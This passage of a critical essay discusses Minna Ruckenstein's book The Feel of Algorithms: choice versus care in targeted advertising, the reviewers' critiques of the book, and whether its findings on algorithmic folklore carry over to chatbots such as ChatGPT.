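Under the logic of choice, a woman who has had a miscarriage deals with advertisements for pregnancy tests herself. She hides them one by one and looks for a setting that covers the whole subject. Under the logic of care, others would do most of this work. The advertiser could stop targeting all women of a certain age and place the advertisement beside articles about getting pregnant, whose readers have chosen the subject. Once she had hidden one advertisement, the platform could permanently stop showing her others on the topic. Legislators would have to set rules for companies that lose money by being considerate, and women who now complain separately could press for those rules together.

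One such rule is in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which since February 2024 has prohibited online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, including health data. This forbids the kind of spying the women suspect. Age, gender and place of residence don't count as sensitive data, so the law still allows the crude sorting that Ruckenstein describes.

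Better care would need less data in this case. With more data, a platform could avoid showing these advertisements to the woman who doesn't want children, but it would show them more often to the woman who is trying to conceive, unless it also had data on how she felt about her chances that week. Placing an advertisement beside a relevant article requires no data about either woman. Letting a woman opt out permanently requires one fact, which she supplies herself. Music is different because good recommendations depend on a long listening history, and the listener can skip a bad one.

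Many people in Ruckenstein's research asked to be understood better, and a logic of care is supposed to take such requests seriously. But it doesn't specify which request should take priority when people also ask for less tracking. Her research on the MyData movement gives further reason for caution. Its developers set out to build "human-centric" data arrangements, but she reports in her 2022 essay that these often ended up tying people efficiently into technological loops.

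The same essay argues that machines can sort data but "cannot feel or make sense of life", and recommends giving up overly optimistic visions of smart machines. It appeared in May 2022, before ChatGPT. A chatbot can now respond sensibly when a woman explains why she doesn't want to hear about pregnancy, which a system that sorts people by age and gender could not do. But she has to explain first, and a machine that could detect this at exactly the right moment without being told would have to monitor her body and moods constantly.

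## How reviewers judged the book

Reviewers in sociology, media studies, geography and anthropology mostly liked *The Feel of Algorithms*. David Beer, a sociologist at the University of York, called it "careful scholarship" in *Information, Communication & Society* in November 2023, six months after publication. Feher reviewed it in the *International Journal of Communication* in March 2024, and Ai Hisano, a historian at the University of Tokyo, reviewed it in *Social & Cultural Geography* that September. Bucher discussed it with two other recent books on algorithms and culture in *Beyond the hype* (*Journal of Communication*, 2025). *American Ethnologist* also published a favourable review. The most recent review, *Book Review* in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, went online in January 2026 and appeared in the June issue.

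### Is the book too gloomy?

Feher thinks that Ruckenstein dwells on a dystopian future and that an optimistic perspective would have balanced the book. Beer, by contrast, points to its "strategic ambivalence", meaning that Ruckenstein avoids simple moral judgements and finds both harm and possibility in the friction between people and systems. She doesn't prescribe a future, and Beer counts this as a strength because it leaves room for other researchers to help imagine one.

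Feher also credits Ruckenstein with a "moderate stance", because she attributes social change to political and economic structures as well as technology. This is compatible with the complaint about dystopia, since a writer can be moderate about causes and still gloomy about the future.

But the complaint is hard to reconcile with the book's contents. Pleasure is the dominant pattern and has its own chapter. According to Co-liberative Computing's summary, the chapter includes people who see artificial intelligence as progress and trust algorithms to help solve big problems. An optimistic forecast would also work against Ruckenstein's aim of balancing a debate that relies too much on "celebratory or oppositional responses to imagined future effects".

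Feher would have a better case against Ruckenstein's treatment of pleasure. Ruckenstein takes people's complaints as a sign that something is wrong, but when people are content, she tends to ask what their contentment hides, such as the constant tracking behind a fitness watch that seems to care about its wearer. She has good reason to ask, because users can't see most of the data collection. But if people come to know algorithms by feeling their actions, a commuter's satisfaction with a bus app should also count as knowledge of that app.

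### Facebook and the professional elite

Feher finds Facebook's dominance in the book only partly justified. She suspects that some platforms were used more intensively than others at different times during the decade of research, and would have liked a separate collection of stories about less dominant ones. Part of the imbalance arose because Granroth recruited partly through Facebook, so her interviewees were likely to have Facebook stories to tell. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) had also focused on Facebook, examining personal stories about its algorithm from tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary users.

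The choice of platform affects Ruckenstein's explanation of why advertisements feel intrusive. An advertisement has less to intrude on in a feed of strangers' videos than among posts by friends and relatives. Complaints can also be quite different on another platform, as with the Spotify listeners who wanted the service to know them better.

A more serious gap concerns systems that don't show people a feed. A Facebook user sees many times a day how the service reacts to her, but somebody who applies for a social benefit gets one decision and can't keep changing the application to see what happens. People's feel for algorithms is therefore probably least reliable where the decisions matter most. Ruckenstein's team has studied such a system in Sweden, but the stories behind her three patterns are mainly about advertisements, feeds and shopping.

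Feher also objects that the research mainly reflects "a professional elite and more experienced users". She sees the same bias in Ruckenstein's concept of "an algorithmic milieu", and thinks the book often overlooks people of other cultures, ages and social backgrounds. Her objection is wrong about the occupations of Granroth's everyday users, who included a chef, a practical nurse and several unemployed people. It is more accurate about the interviews as a whole, because 14 of the 39 were with marketers or people who knew something about marketing. Ruckenstein's work on the MyData movement also brought her into contact with developers.

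Feher is right about age, since most of the everyday users were young. This probably affects the findings on fear in particular. Co-liberative Computing reports that digital fear affects people more if they feel less confident with technology. If older Finns tend to be less confident, Granroth missed many of the people most affected by digital fear, and her interviews understate how common it is. Recruiting through Facebook also makes it hard to find people who never joined, although Ruckenstein does discuss people left out of the digital future.

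Feher's point about geography is harder to judge. Ruckenstein chose one country deliberately, and a close study of Finland would need American interviewees only to support claims about algorithmic culture in general. Segijn and colleagues found that the belief that phones listen to conversations is considerably more common in the United States than in the Netherlands or Poland, so the mixture of pleasure, fear and irritation may well vary between countries too.

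### Is irritation new?

Hisano called Ruckenstein's book "a welcome intervention" and valued how it combines media studies and anthropology with research on emotion. She also asked when and how pleasure became the dominant pattern and irritation the emerging one, and found the book unclear about the historical and social conditions behind these patterns. She suggested that irritation may be liminal, a possibility always present at the edge of algorithmic culture, rather than a new development.

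Irritation at a system's crude categories is older than the book's fieldwork. In November 2002, about fifteen years before Granroth's first interviews, Jeffrey Zaslow reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on owners of TiVo, a digital television recorder that chose programmes it predicted they would like. One film executive suspected that his TiVo had classified him as gay. Irritated by the stereotype, he tried to train the system by recording war films, and it started giving him documentaries about Nazis.

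Williams's usage offers Ruckenstein a partial defence, because he didn't require an emergent feeling to be one that nobody had felt before. In *Marxism and Literature*, he reserved "emergent" in the strict sense for practices that offer a real alternative to the dominant culture, as opposed to merely novel ones that may belong to its next phase. He also thought that structures of feeling relate mainly to emergent forms. Irritation is therefore the closest of Ruckenstein's three patterns to his original concept, and the example of the TiVo owner doesn't rule it out as emergent. But Ruckenstein still has to show that irritation leads people away from the present arrangement.

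That is difficult because Williams also observed that a dominant culture tries to absorb whatever emerges. The button for hiding an advertisement, for example, gives irritated users something to do and gives the platform more data about them. Ruckenstein hopes that these users will go further and make demands together. Dawn Nafus, in an endorsement of the book, also finds "the seeds of collective change" in reactions that seem merely psychological. If Hisano is right, people could stay irritated for decades without making such demands.

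Comparable interviews from two periods would help to settle the matter, but Granroth's five repeat interviews are too few. Ruckenstein and Granroth's article shows that everyday users in 2017 already had mixed feelings about targeted advertising. It can't show when these feelings arose, or whether one was growing relative to the others.

### What the disciplines valued

The reviewer for *American Ethnologist* expected anthropologists to appreciate that Ruckenstein "brackets the truth value" of what people say about algorithms, meaning that she sets aside whether it is true and studies how it affects their lives. Anthropologists have long worked this way. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of Central Africa in the late 1920s, described how an old granary might collapse on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they blamed witchcraft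 for its falling when those particular people were underneath. Although Evans-Pritchard didn't believe in witches, he learned from their explanation how the Azande thought about misfortune.

Maisa's theory about the insurance call has a similar role. Coincidence can explain the call, but it gives her no reason why she got it that day.

Ruckenstein doesn't consistently set aside the question of whether people's beliefs about algorithms are true, though. Her explanation of the pregnancy-test advertisements implies that women who suspect closer spying are mistaken. Her larger claims also depend on the truth of such beliefs. For example, she thinks that feelings help people recognise troubling practices, which is possible only if those practices exist. The praise in *American Ethnologist* doesn't support claims of this kind.

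The media scholar Bucher welcomed Ruckenstein's "challenge to the pervasive analogy between algorithms and rationality". In Ruckenstein's examples, users' feelings also influence what the system does next, as when an irritated user hides an advertisement. People who accept the analogy think of an algorithm as pure calculation, and of feelings as something that ignorant users add to it.

Bucher also praised Ruckenstein for distinguishing emotional reactions to algorithms from a deeper, intuitive "feel" for them. This is roughly the difference between getting angry at an old car and knowing how far to press its clutch. The distinction is useful, but a feel for a system shows mainly in how people use it, and interviews don't record that.

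Beer observed that Ruckenstein sees algorithms mainly "through the lens of those engaging with their outputs". He placed her among a growing number of scholars who treat algorithms as ordinary but powerful participants in social life.

Feher liked the discussion of choice and care best. She reads it as a "twin view" that pairs personal with technological responsibility, and recommends the book to policymakers and technology professionals. But Ruckenstein presents care as an alternative to individual choice, so Feher is praising a more conciliatory argument than the one in the book. A company could satisfy much of Feher's version by adding a page of settings, which would leave most of the work to the user.

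### From feeds to chatbots

Bucher wrote her review essay partly because she was alarmed to hear students, journalists and policymakers discuss AI as if the terms "algorithm", "data" and "computation" had never existed. She heads a research hub on reimagining AI and often gives talks on the subject in Norway. She accepts that ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney were new in making AI easy for ordinary people to use. But generative AI still runs on algorithms, so she thinks decades of earlier research can help people put the excitement into perspective.

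Her conclusion is sensible, but it needs more support. Generative AI runs on algorithms in the engineers' sense, but so does a pocket calculator, so that alone doesn't show that Ruckenstein's findings apply to chatbots. They apply only if people meet chatbots under similar conditions, which they largely do. In both cases, people use systems that react to them, that companies change often and that they can't inspect, so they exchange theories about how the systems work.

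For example, in December 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some guessed that it had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Benj Edwards reported in *Ars Technica* that a developer, Rob Lynch, had tested this by giving the model different dates. Its answers were slightly shorter when he told it the month was December than when he told it the month was May. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, could not reproduce the result. The theory was algorithmic folklore, but unlike Maisa, the people who shared it could test it.

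Ruckenstein's work on autonomy may also be useful here. In their study of personalised news, Rydenfelt and colleagues quote her and Savolainen's observation that "it is often not clear whether and how behavior is one's own". For example, someone who writes a letter with a chatbot's help may not be able to say which of the opinions in the letter she held before she started.

Chatbots also give new meaning to the idea that "algorithms are human too", which Feher quotes from the introduction. Ruckenstein uses the phrase to describe the connections that algorithmic systems create between humans and machines, and adds that people treat algorithms differently if they think of them as human. A chatbot is easier to think of as human than a Facebook feed is, because it replies in sentences and users can ask it why it gave a particular answer. Its explanation may be wrong, but if users believe it and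 repeat it to others, some of the folklore about the chatbot will come from the chatbot.
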